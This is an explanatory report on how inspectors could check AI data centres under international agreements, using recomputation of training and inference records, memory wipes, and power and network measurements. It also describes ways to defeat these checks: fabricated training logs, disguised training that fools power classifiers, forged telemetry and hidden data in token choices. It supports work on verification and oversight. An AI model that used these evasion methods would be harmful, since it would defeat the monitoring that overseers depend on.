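Later researchers have changed where the hashes come from. Shavit's design depends on the chip's own software, so both sides would have to trust the chip and its maker. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that rival states will ever find a complex chip they both trust, and would instead take the hashes from simple devices attached to the data centre's network cables. Baker and colleagues keep features built into the chip as one of six possible layers of checking, but warn that operators might have to replace insecure chips. Researchers have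 also extended the method from training to inference, the running of a finished model.

### How many records to check

Suppose that a fraction f of the records is false and that inspectors check n of them, drawn at random from a very large number. Each check has a chance of 1 − f of landing on a true record, so the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Share of records that is false | 30 checked | 300 checked | 3,000 checked |
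|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 1% | 26% | 95% | Almost certain |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |

To have a 95 per cent chance of checking at least one false record, inspectors need about 3 ÷ f random checks, where f is the share of records that are false. The total number of records hardly matters, so a large data centre needs no more checks than a small one with the same share of false records. The meteorological institute that lent its computer to the weapons laboratory for four hours a night would have had to falsify a sixth of its records to hide this. Inspectors who recomputed 17 randomly chosen hours would have had a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one falsified hour.

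The formula assumes that recomputation always exposes a false record and never flags a true one. If one honest record in a hundred failed the test and 1 per cent of the records were false, 300 checks would produce about three real alarms and three false ones, with nothing to tell them apart. Cankaya points out that a mismatch may come from cheating, from a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory or from a mistake in the checking software. Operators who can blame a malfunction have less to fear from a failed check, but an agreement that treats every fault as a breach will not last long. Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on a series of further disclosures to establish whether a mismatch was an error or deliberate. A more exact test would leave fewer mismatches to dispute, and much of the research since 2025 has aimed to make recomputation exact.

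### Recomputing a training run

Training a large model a second time to check the first run would be very expensive and still inconclusive. Training starts from random weights, so two runs of the same procedure produce different models. But repeating a short stretch of training from the same saved weights, with the same data in the same order, should produce almost the same weights as the original.

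Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tested a check of this kind on 2,700 training runs of three small networks, with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters (weights) each. In some runs they tampered with the training steps, mislabelled the data or made up the whole record. The trainer hashed its saved states after each pass through the data. The verifier then chose segments at random, using a number generated only after the trainer had committed to the hashes, and reran them. A separate statistical test compared the run's recorded behaviour with a reference run that the verifier had trained.

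Together, the two tests had F1 scores of 0.966, 0.906 and 0.976 on the three networks, where 1 means no missed cheats and no false alarms. They rejected between 0 and 4.4 per cent of the honest runs. The statistical test did not detect a fabricated record that copied statistics from a real run, and only rerunning segments exposed it. The chance of catching wholly fabricated segments roughly followed the sampling formula.

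Checking took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as training the network once, which would be prohibitive for a large model. Most of that compute went to the reference run. Rerunning the sampled segments took less than 1.5 seconds per submission and was the step that caught the fabricated records, so it is the step worth trying on larger models.

Nguyen and colleagues had to allow a margin for rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers affects the result. With three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 disappears in the rounding, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. An AI accelerator splits a long sum among thousands of small processors, and the split varies between chips. Over thousands of training steps, the rounding differences add up to a visibly different model.

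In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed the margin by fixing the order of every addition, the order of the data and the source of random numbers. Their company, Gensyn, trained a language model with 1.61 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training took 29.5 days on 48 H100s. Anyone can replay a single training step on an ordinary computer, even one with a different make of chip, and get exactly the same bits.

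The run had about 85,000 steps. At the speeds Donaghy and colleagues report, one H100 would need about a quarter of an hour to replay a step, so it could check 1 per cent of them in about nine days. That sample would almost certainly expose a run in which a tenth of the steps were false. But it would have only a 1 per cent chance of including one particular false step, and Donaghy and colleagues note that a few data points are enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger. They propose that many volunteers check different steps until they have covered the whole run. An inspector enforcing a limit on the size of runs could rely on a sample, because one false step hardly changes a run's size.

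The exactly reproducible training software was about five times slower than well-optimised ordinary software on the same 48 chips. Gensyn had already switched to 8-bit arithmetic to save time. With the more usual 16-bit numbers, the reproducible software was twelve times slower on a single server. *Verde* (2025) reports a much smaller overhead, about 60 per cent, for a similar model on one older chip. The fivefold figure is probably the better guide for a leading developer, who would be giving up highly optimised software. Cankaya would like the whole checking system to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent.

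Exact results also make disputes easier to settle. In *Verde*'s method, two parties that ran the same job and got different answers compare their saved states to find the first step where they differ, and then the single operation within it that differs. A referee recomputes only that operation. If the parties halved the range of steps in dispute each time, they would need at most 17 comparisons to find the step in a run of 85,000. The referee does little computing, but someone must have run the whole job a second time, so the method suits settling an accusation better than routine inspection.

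A fabricated training record can also pass a check by recomputation. Nguyen and colleagues cite work showing that a cheater can construct training logs that pass earlier versions of these checks, using less computation than real training would take. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to pass such checks as an unsolved problem.

### Recomputing a model's answers

A model produces its answer one token at a time. It scores every possible next token, adds a random number to each score so that its answers vary, and picks the token with the highest total. In one experiment, a model that received the same question 1,000 times without the random numbers still gave 80 different answers because of rounding.

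*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to check answers despite this. The operator and the verifier use the same random seed, so both should pick the same token nearly every time. In the paper's tests more than 98 per cent of tokens matched, and where they differed there were usually only two or three plausible candidates. The verifier measures how far the operator's token scored below its own choice and averages this over many tokens. The average gap will be larger if the operator runs a different model from the declared one, or a version of it that needs less computing power.

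With 300 tokens of output, roughly a page of text, the method could tell a model from a copy whose weights had been compressed to four bits. Its score for separating honest from altered output was above 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It had more trouble detecting a slight change in how much randomness the operator allowed when honest operators might be using either of two kinds of chip. The verifier then had to tolerate more variation in honest output, which hid the change.

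Karvonen and colleagues needed only two tokens to detect the compression when they also used a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. Such a fingerprint shows that the declared model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it, so they compare the tokens themselves as well.

Checking an answer takes less computing than producing it. The model writes its tokens one after another, but the verifier already has them all and can process them together, typically three to five times as fast by Karvonen and colleagues' figures. *VeriLLM* (2025) puts the computing needed for its own method at about 1 per cent of the original work. Inspectors who check only a sample would need a small fraction of that.

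Even a 2 per cent mismatch could let an operator pass off a deliberate change as rounding, or hide information in the choice between near-equal tokens. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that most of the apparent randomness is not random. Standard inference software gave identical results every time on the same model of chip, as long as it handled the same number of requests together. The one exception was a group of routines for certain compressed models, which add partial results in whatever order they arrive.

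The operator therefore has to record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips, and the number of requests in each batch. All of these except the batch size rarely change. Cankaya then wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates the rounding of four Nvidia chips. It reproduced blocks of a 4-billion-parameter model with no mismatches, in one test across 71 million intermediate numbers.

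Such a verifier would not need a large cluster. In Cankaya's example, inspectors recompute 3,200 exchanges of 6,000 tokens each, which gives them a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator who has falsified one record in a thousand. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, the recomputation takes about a hundred-thousandth of the daily computing behind OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models. Three server processors could do the arithmetic in a day, but imitating the chips adds work that would perhaps require thirty processors.

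The experiments covered inference only. Training uses more of the routines whose results depend on the order of arrival. Exact alternatives exist, but Cankaya did not test them. The imitation program also does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which include most leading models and use only part of their weights for each token.

Companies have their own reasons to want such checks. According to FAR.AI's report on the *AViD Workshop 2026*, participants thought that proving which version of a model is running was feasible with current methods and commercially useful. A customer could confirm that the model answering its questions was the one outside evaluators had tested. Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that signs a model's outputs.

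### Showing that the other chips were idle

An operator's records may all be accurate and still omit work done on some of its chips. The bookkeeping that could expose gaps in a supercomputer's usage log could also expose this omission, but again someone other than the operator has to measure the idle time. They could use power and network measurements, or require proof from the supposedly idle chips that they have no room for other work.

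*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes puzzles that a verifier sends to a chip at random times. Each puzzle takes a lot of parallel arithmetic and a large part of the chip's memory, so a chip that answers before the deadline cannot have been doing much else. The puzzles need to occupy the units that multiply matrices, because AI models use those units for nearly all their computation. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers a version in which proofs of this kind take up more than 95 per cent of a developer's computing, leaving at most 5 per cent for secret work. But a chip that is solving puzzles uses electricity and does nothing useful, so unless there is an agreement to halt training, the method suits chips that would otherwise be idle.

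A verifier can also have a machine's memory wiped, a method the engineering company Amodo Design has been testing. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, explains the procedure. The verifier sends a short random key, from which the machine calculates enough numbers to fill its memory. The verifier then asks for the numbers at random locations, with a deadline too short for the machine to recalculate them. A machine that answers correctly must have stored the numbers, and so has no space left for a half-trained model or stolen weights.

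In a first trial, the company wiped more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of memory in a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card. From tests on Nvidia's H200 chips, it estimated that wiping one tray of a GB200, a later Nvidia server, would take about 43 minutes. Including the tray's disks could raise this to more than 24 hours, because disks slow down sharply once their fast cache is full. The company hopes to leave less than a gigabyte unwiped, for the operating system and drivers. All the connected machines have to wipe their memory at the same time, or the operator could move its data from one to another.

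*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests wiping memory every few minutes, so that developers could not move new results out in time. Amodo Design estimates that this is not yet possible. Less frequent wipes would still be useful, because training depends on saved states and a secret run that lost them would have to start again. But a wipe shows only what is in memory when the verifier requests it, so it would miss a short calculation that had already finished and sent its answer elsewhere.

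### What is left for the visitor

Inspectors would still have to visit. Someone has to count the chips and confirm their identities before the bookkeeping can work, install the monitoring equipment, and make sure that no cable bypasses it. In Cankaya's design, sensors and guards continuously monitor who enters the site, what they touch, the cabling, and any unusual radio signals or sounds. Inspectors come at random to examine the seals and the simple optical parts that control where information goes, such as a splitter made of fused glass fibre, which both sides can check under a microscope. The operator may insist that inspection teams include people of different backgrounds who watch one another.

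If the chips store fingerprints, as Shavit proposed, the inspector would also sample the chips. Suppose a forbidden run used 1,000 of a company's 50,000 chips, and each of these stored at least one fingerprint during the run. An inspector who read 149 chips at random would have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 1,000. The inspector would need access to the building, as the visitors of the 1990s did, but would not have to recognise a suspicious program on sight.

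### Keeping models and data secret

An inspector cannot recompute a job without its code and data, and operators will be reluctant to hand these over. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this a major downside of the method. If AI becomes central to national security, a government may guard this information as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. A cloud company would also be exposing its customers' data.

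Cankaya proposes keeping the confidential records in the operator's building and sending only hashes outside. The recomputation would take place on site, in a sealed room whose only outside connections would be a few controlled links. The room would hold three small sets of computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All three would receive the same records and have to agree before any result left the room. The result would normally include little more than which records had passed, and the operator would see everything that went out.

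The verifier could also use fast AI chips that it does not fully trust. It would give them a job's inputs but not the operator's declared answer, so that a compromised chip could not copy it. A verifier's computer could still leak one bit of information each time it deliberately disagreed with the declared answer. Cankaya proposes that the parties set a limit on the number of disagreements and investigate if there are more.

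Cryptography may eventually make the sealed room unnecessary. With a zero-knowledge proof, the operator can prove mathematically that it ran a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. Such proofs are still far too slow for this purpose. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needed 986 seconds of preparation and 803 seconds of proving for one step of a 13-billion-parameter model. At those rates, preparing and proving an answer of 2,000 tokens would take about 41 days. Special hardware might help, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) found that only three of the twenty designs it surveyed had been tried on machine learning, and only on convolutional networks, an older type used mainly for images.

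Cankaya presents the whole system as a draft and asks readers to find its faults. Nobody has yet attacked a working version at scale. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* announces a small start, with two servers of eight H100s each. An independent team will try to defeat the checks, using a test plan that the company will not see in advance, and the results will be public even if they are unfavourable.

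### Work that never enters the records

Even a perfect audit of one data centre gives inspectors no information about another they don't know exists. Baker and colleagues treat hidden data centres as a separate problem, for which they would rely largely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. They also limit their aims to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which are harder to hide than a single rack.

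The audit could make this problem worse. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* argued that exact reproducibility would slow down honest and forbidden work alike, and that any software update could break it. Operators would then have a strong reason to keep their serious work on unmonitored chips. OPEN-1B's fivefold slowdown supports the objection for training. It is weaker for inference, where Cankaya did not need slower settings and the Chinese company DeepSeek reports running a large model reproducibly with very little overhead. The objection also assumes that a developer can get enough unmonitored chips, which depends on how well governments track sales.

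### When the record is true and the work is forbidden

Recomputation confirms that the operator ran the jobs it reported. A weapon-design job will pass the test if the operator recorded it truthfully, so somebody still has to decide whether the work was allowed. The method in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) supplies evidence for that decision but does not make it.

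Inspectors need only count operations to check a limit on the size of training runs, and only compare hashes to check a list of approved models. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors could run safety tests on a declared model once they know it is the real one. Cankaya proposes that programs in the sealed room check the sampled inputs and outputs for forbidden uses. Because the hashes last, inspectors could recheck old records with better programs, so an operator would have to worry about what later software might detect.

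A ban on military work is much harder to apply, even with a complete and accurate record. An army's request to summarise delivery schedules can look just like a supermarket's, much as the KGB's searches for travellers would have looked like ordinary bookings. The only difference may be the customer's identity, which inspectors can't establish by recomputing the work.

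## Checking AI workloads from power use, network traffic and other physical signals

An operator's records cover only the work it chooses to record, but every working chip uses electricity, gives off heat and sends data along cables. Inspectors could measure all of this without the operator's files. The visitors of the 1990s took no such measurements, and they would probably have learned little from a meter, since weather forecasts and blast simulations put similar loads on a computer. Training an AI model and serving a finished one to customers are much easier to tell apart.

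### The rhythm of a training run

To train a large model, thousands of chips each work on their own share of the data and then exchange results, so that every copy of the weights receives the same update. No chip can start the next step until the slowest has finished, so they all draw full power together while they calculate and less while they exchange data. This cycle repeats roughly once a second for days or months. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses figures that other researchers took from published measurements, in which the calculating phase fills 55 to 80 per cent of each cycle and power falls by about 30 per cent between calculating phases.

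When the same chips serve customers, requests arrive at random times and need answers of different lengths. The software adds requests to the batch and removes them at every step, and groups of chips serving different customers don't need to synchronize with each other.

Suppose a site has 10,000 chips that draw 850 watts each at full load. If every chip's draw drops by 30 per cent at the same moment, the site's consumption falls by about 2.5 megawatts and recovers within a second. If each chip's draw varies by the same amount but independently of the others, the changes mostly cancel, and the total typically swings by only about 25 kilowatts.

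A single chip has almost no such rhythm, but its power use still differs between training and serving. Each training step has a forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, a backward pass, which works out how to change each weight, and an optimiser update, which makes the changes. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip's power dips briefly. Serving needs only the forward pass, so it doesn't produce this dip.

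### Four experiments

Researchers tested these differences at three measurement points in 2026. Rahman and Tajdari (*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 2026) used the counters built into Nvidia's chips. Gargiulo and Kulp (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026) and Kimpson (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, 2026) measured the current in a single chip's power cable. Kimpson, Baker and Graham had no real recordings from a whole building's meter, so they simulated them.

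| Experiment | Readings | Hardware | Work recorded | Undisguised work | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine counters, once a second | Nine Nvidia models, up to eight chips together | 1,404 runs of 162 workloads | 98.2% classified correctly | 43–87% caught for the hardest disguises |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current, 10 million times a second | One H200 | 1,610 five-second traces from 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads | 97% classified correctly | At least 99% caught for three disguises, 48–88% for a fourth |
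| Kimpson | Current, about 200,000 times a second | One H200 | 23.4 hours, using one small model | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | All 188 hidden spells of training caught |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Total power, 20 times a second | None (simulated) | 200 five-minute traces of each kind per test | At least 96% of training caught, with 1% false alarms | 27% of five-minute traces caught for the strongest disguise |

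The evidence comes from only four experiments. Two used one chip each, and none metered a working data centre.

Nvidia's management software reports how busy a chip is, its memory use, power, temperature, clock speeds and data traffic. Reading these figures does not slow the chip or expose the customer's data. Rahman and Tajdari used a classifier to detect training from such figures. In each of five rounds, they invented new disguises for training and then retrained the classifier on them. The retrained classifier caught every disguise it had already met, but did worst on unfamiliar ones whose designer could study the previous classifier. Training spread over several chips was harder to hide, and the classifier caught at least 99.6 per cent of it even with unfamiliar disguises.

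The classifier also flagged about 3 per cent of the work that was not training. At a site with 10,000 chips, none of them used for training, that would be about 300 false alarms at any moment. An inspector could wait for several alarms in a row before acting, but that would not help if an unusual job that was not training set off the classifier every time.

The greater difficulty is that software reads the counters, and an operator who controls the software can forge the readings or replay old ones. An outside inspector would need chips that protect and sign their readings. A cloud company can put more trust in readings from its own tenants' workloads, because a tenant controls only its own programs. The company could learn that a customer was training a model without breaking a promise not to look at the customer's code.

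Gargiulo and Kulp measured current with a probe clamped round the cable that feeds the chip, so they did not need the operator's software. Their classifier worked on models that were not in its training data, and the optimiser update was the clearest sign of training. They then tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent. The most successful disguise hid brief updates to a small part of the model among a large amount of ordinary serving. Adding a rule to detect the dip in power during the update raised detection of that disguise to at least 98 per cent.

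A classifier trained on examples of cheating may miss a kind of cheating that nobody thought of. Kimpson instead recorded only the permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. In the test, the operator declared that the chip generated text, read prompts or stood idle. The monitor detected hidden training after a median of three seconds, without having been given any examples of training.

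The monitor's reliability then depends on the recording of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the idle time on the test day, an obvious failure. The failure was worse when the operator trained a model while the inspectors were recording, because it was harder to notice. About 90 seconds of training in a half-hour recording was enough to make the monitor miss one form of hidden training, and there were no false alarms to reveal the problem. The inspectors would therefore have to be in the building, and in control of the chip, when they made the recording.

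Kimpson mentions earlier studies that identified programs on supercomputers from their power draw, but those studies assumed the operator had nothing to hide. Physical signals from the machine rooms of the 1990s may therefore also have helped tell programs apart, at least when the programs differed more than a weather forecast and a blast simulation do.

A meter on the building's main supply is much easier to install than a probe on every chip. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method from sonar to find the training rhythm in the meter's readings. Their program splits five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strongly the power varies at each rate between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. It then looks for a strong variation that persists from piece to piece, even if its rate drifts.

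The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one-second averaging, detection fell to 32 per cent because each reading covered about one full cycle and averaged its high and low together.

The strongest disguise made the training schedule very irregular. It hid 73 per cent of the five-minute traces, but a training run lasts much longer than that. Over a simulated day, the method caught 87 per cent of runs disguised this way, with about one false alarm per thousand days of honest use. The other 13 per cent escaped because the disguise worked better at some rhythms than at others. A few runs were flagged hardly more often than honest serving, so watching them for longer would not have helped much. In a small trial on a real chip, the disguise also raised the computing needed to train the model by 93 per cent. If that held for large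 models, which nobody has tested, the operator would need nearly twice as many chips or nearly twice as much time.

Legitimate work, such as testing a model on a large fixed set of questions, can produce a similar rhythm in power use. So can a chip's own power-control circuit. A site with permission for small training runs would also set off the detector. Conversely, a battery between the chips and the meter could smooth the rhythm away, and an operator might install one simply to reduce strain on the electricity grid. Inspectors could put a second meter between the battery and the chips if they knew the battery was there.

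### How much computing, as well as what kind

A rule that limits the size of training runs requires a count of operations, and total electricity use is a poor guide to that count. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured between 0.8 and 19.5 trillionths of a joule per operation on Nvidia's A100 chip, mainly because arithmetic on shorter numbers uses less energy. One joule can therefore power about 50 billion of the most energy-intensive operations or 1.3 trillion of the least.

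One analysis assumed that inspectors could already confirm the declared work and its numerical precision. In the worst case, the power readings still left room for hidden work equal to 1.16 times everything the chip could have done at the declared precision. The figure can exceed one because hidden work may run faster at lower precision. The analysis also gave an actual schedule that hid work equal to at least 0.41 times the chip's capacity. The worst case fell to 0.059 under the strictest conditions considered, which included letting inspectors rerun the declared work. Power readings are therefore useful alongside recomputation but a weak substitute for it. For now, AI laws rely on what companies report about the size of their training runs, according to the forum post *flop around and find out llm training workload size*.

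### Traffic between chips and out of the building

The amount of data that chips exchange is another sign of training. A copy of a model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, has to exchange about 200 gigabytes at every training step, while a customer's question and a thousand-word answer come to less than 10 kilobytes. Baker and colleagues propose network taps, devices that would copy a random sample of the data passing between racks, servers or individual chips. Inspectors would compare the sample with what the declared work should have produced.

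The usefulness of a network tap depends on where it is placed. Inside a server, training and serving can both involve heavy traffic, since both require splitting a large model among several chips. For this reason, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart doubt in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that traffic inside a server distinguishes the two well. The difference should be clearer in traffic between servers. The fastest links between chips are often proprietary and built into the same package, so tapping them would require redesigning the hardware. Taps farther from the chips miss part of the traffic, and a tap on encrypted data is little use without the key.

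Scher and Thiergart also considered judging a job by the number of chips it uses. A cloud company might find this useful, but a state hiding one large job could divide it into many smaller ones.

Inspectors could also restrict network traffic instead of measuring it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would let its inspectorate require slow connections between chips. With 2025 methods, chips on slow cables could serve a model but could not practically train a large one. This resembles GAO's idea of selling computers that nobody could expand, and a visitor could check it by looking at the cables. The restriction would stop working if someone found a way to train with much less traffic, and the draft would restrict research into training over scattered chips.

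A chat service exchanges small messages with the outside world all day, while a training run needs little from outside once its data has arrived and ends with one large file. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* proposes a gateway at the edge of the site that would capture, hash and timestamp everything entering or leaving. The operator would later have to show that its declared jobs accounted for all of it. So far the gateway is only a schematic design. It would miss a disk carried out by hand, and it would not distinguish a shell company's address from a real customer's.

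### Instruments, visits and the view from outside

A meter left on site would record jobs run at night, which people visiting during office hours would miss. Unlike the sealed recorders of 1994, it would not rely on data sent by the computer's operating system.

| | One visit | Meters and taps left on site | Satellite images and utility records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time covered | A day or so | Every hour, while the instruments work | Months, in little detail |
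| Identity of the chips | Yes, with a signed check | No | No |
| Training or serving | Only what runs that day | Usually, unless the operator disguises it well | Hardly |
| Undeclared sites | No | No | Large ones |

Inspectors still need to visit sites where instruments are installed. Baker and colleagues note that they might have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators, and compare the meter readings with the cooling equipment and the heat leaving the building. Inspectors could read the devices on site while the owner watches, as IAEA inspectors do at nuclear plants. The owner could take apart a random sample of the devices to check that they had no other function. Precise checks might require a sensor on every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One sensor per rack would be far cheaper but would leave larger errors.

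How easily a data centre can be detected from outside depends mostly on its size. According to the draft treaty's commentary, sites with 100,000 H100s or the equivalent are hard to hide, and intelligence services could probably find those with about 10,000, whose chips alone draw some 7 megawatts. The commentary describes detection as uncertain at 1,000 chips and difficult below 100.

Satellite images can show a large building with a lot of cooling, and an electricity company can report how much power the site uses. Neither can show power use rising and falling once a second, because utility records usually give totals for a quarter of an hour or more. Hourly totals might hint at training, since customer demand tends to rise and fall over the day while a training run continues. But an operator can fill the quiet hours with other work, as many honest operators do. Baker and colleagues treat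 satellite images only as a supplement.

### What inspectors would do

The draft treaty has the fullest plan for inspectors. It aims to stop anyone from building an AI far more capable than humans. Many governments may not share that aim, but the inspection scheme could also serve narrower rules. Countries would gather nearly all their AI chips into declared sites and accept continuous checks on their use. The inspectorate could choose among resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, monitoring built into the chips, and reruns of declared work. If none of these gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off and inspectors would verify that they stayed off. Military and other sensitive sites could have more automatic equipment and admit fewer foreigners.

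The commentary cites established inspection practices as precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and American slaughterhouses may not operate without an inspector present. The IAEA relies on more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors stationed outside former missile plants could weigh and sometimes x-ray large vehicles leaving, but could not go inside. A data centre that refused entry to foreigners might accept a similar arrangement, with power meters and network taps at its boundary.

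Resident inspectors need not be prohibitively expensive. At five people per site, the figure used earlier for guarding a supercomputer, 100 large data centres would need 500 inspectors, a quarter of the number needed for the first year's exported supercomputers. The number is smaller because computing power is concentrated in a few large sites, and the saving would disappear if inspectors had to cover every small cluster.

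*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) is more cautious, proposing trial audits and inspections only at the largest clusters, after several earlier stages of cooperation, and with care for trade secrets. The IAEA did not have its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as possible today but too labour-intensive to be continuous, which is the main argument for leaving instruments on site. It also cites a four-level scheme for auditing AI companies, whose top level combines short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample hardware and constant monitoring for deception. The scheme's designers did not think the top level was feasible yet.

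Baker and colleagues also propose that inspectors talk to staff. A large AI project involves hundreds of people, many of whom know what it is for. Employees would take turns visiting an office controlled by the inspectors, all for the same length of time, so that the employer could not tell who had reported something. Including only the most relevant staff would reduce the number of visits. A government that chose its staff carefully and told each of them very little might still keep the project's purpose secret.

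### The same signals for any purpose

A rhythm measured in a site's power use or other physical signals can show that the site is training a model, and the number of chips working in step gives some idea of the scale. The rhythm cannot show whether the model will be used to translate novels or plan air strikes, or who will receive it. Copying the network traffic would give inspectors more evidence, but they would then be reading the operator's data, which raises objections of its own.

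Serving is even harder to check. The draft treaty's commentary says it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. It says AI companies already scan requests for signs of misuse, such as attempts to make biological weapons, but expresses doubt that the scanning is comprehensive. Power and traffic readings would not replace this scanning, because a dangerous answer uses about as much electricity as a harmless one of the same length.

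Suppose the meteorological institute now owns a few thousand AI accelerators and has told inspectors that it uses them only to run a finished forecasting model. If the weapons laboratory borrows them at night to train its own model, a good meter on the power supply would probably detect the pattern of power use typical of training before morning. If the laboratory instead runs a model it has already trained elsewhere, the readings would look like those from running a finished model, which is the use the institute declared.
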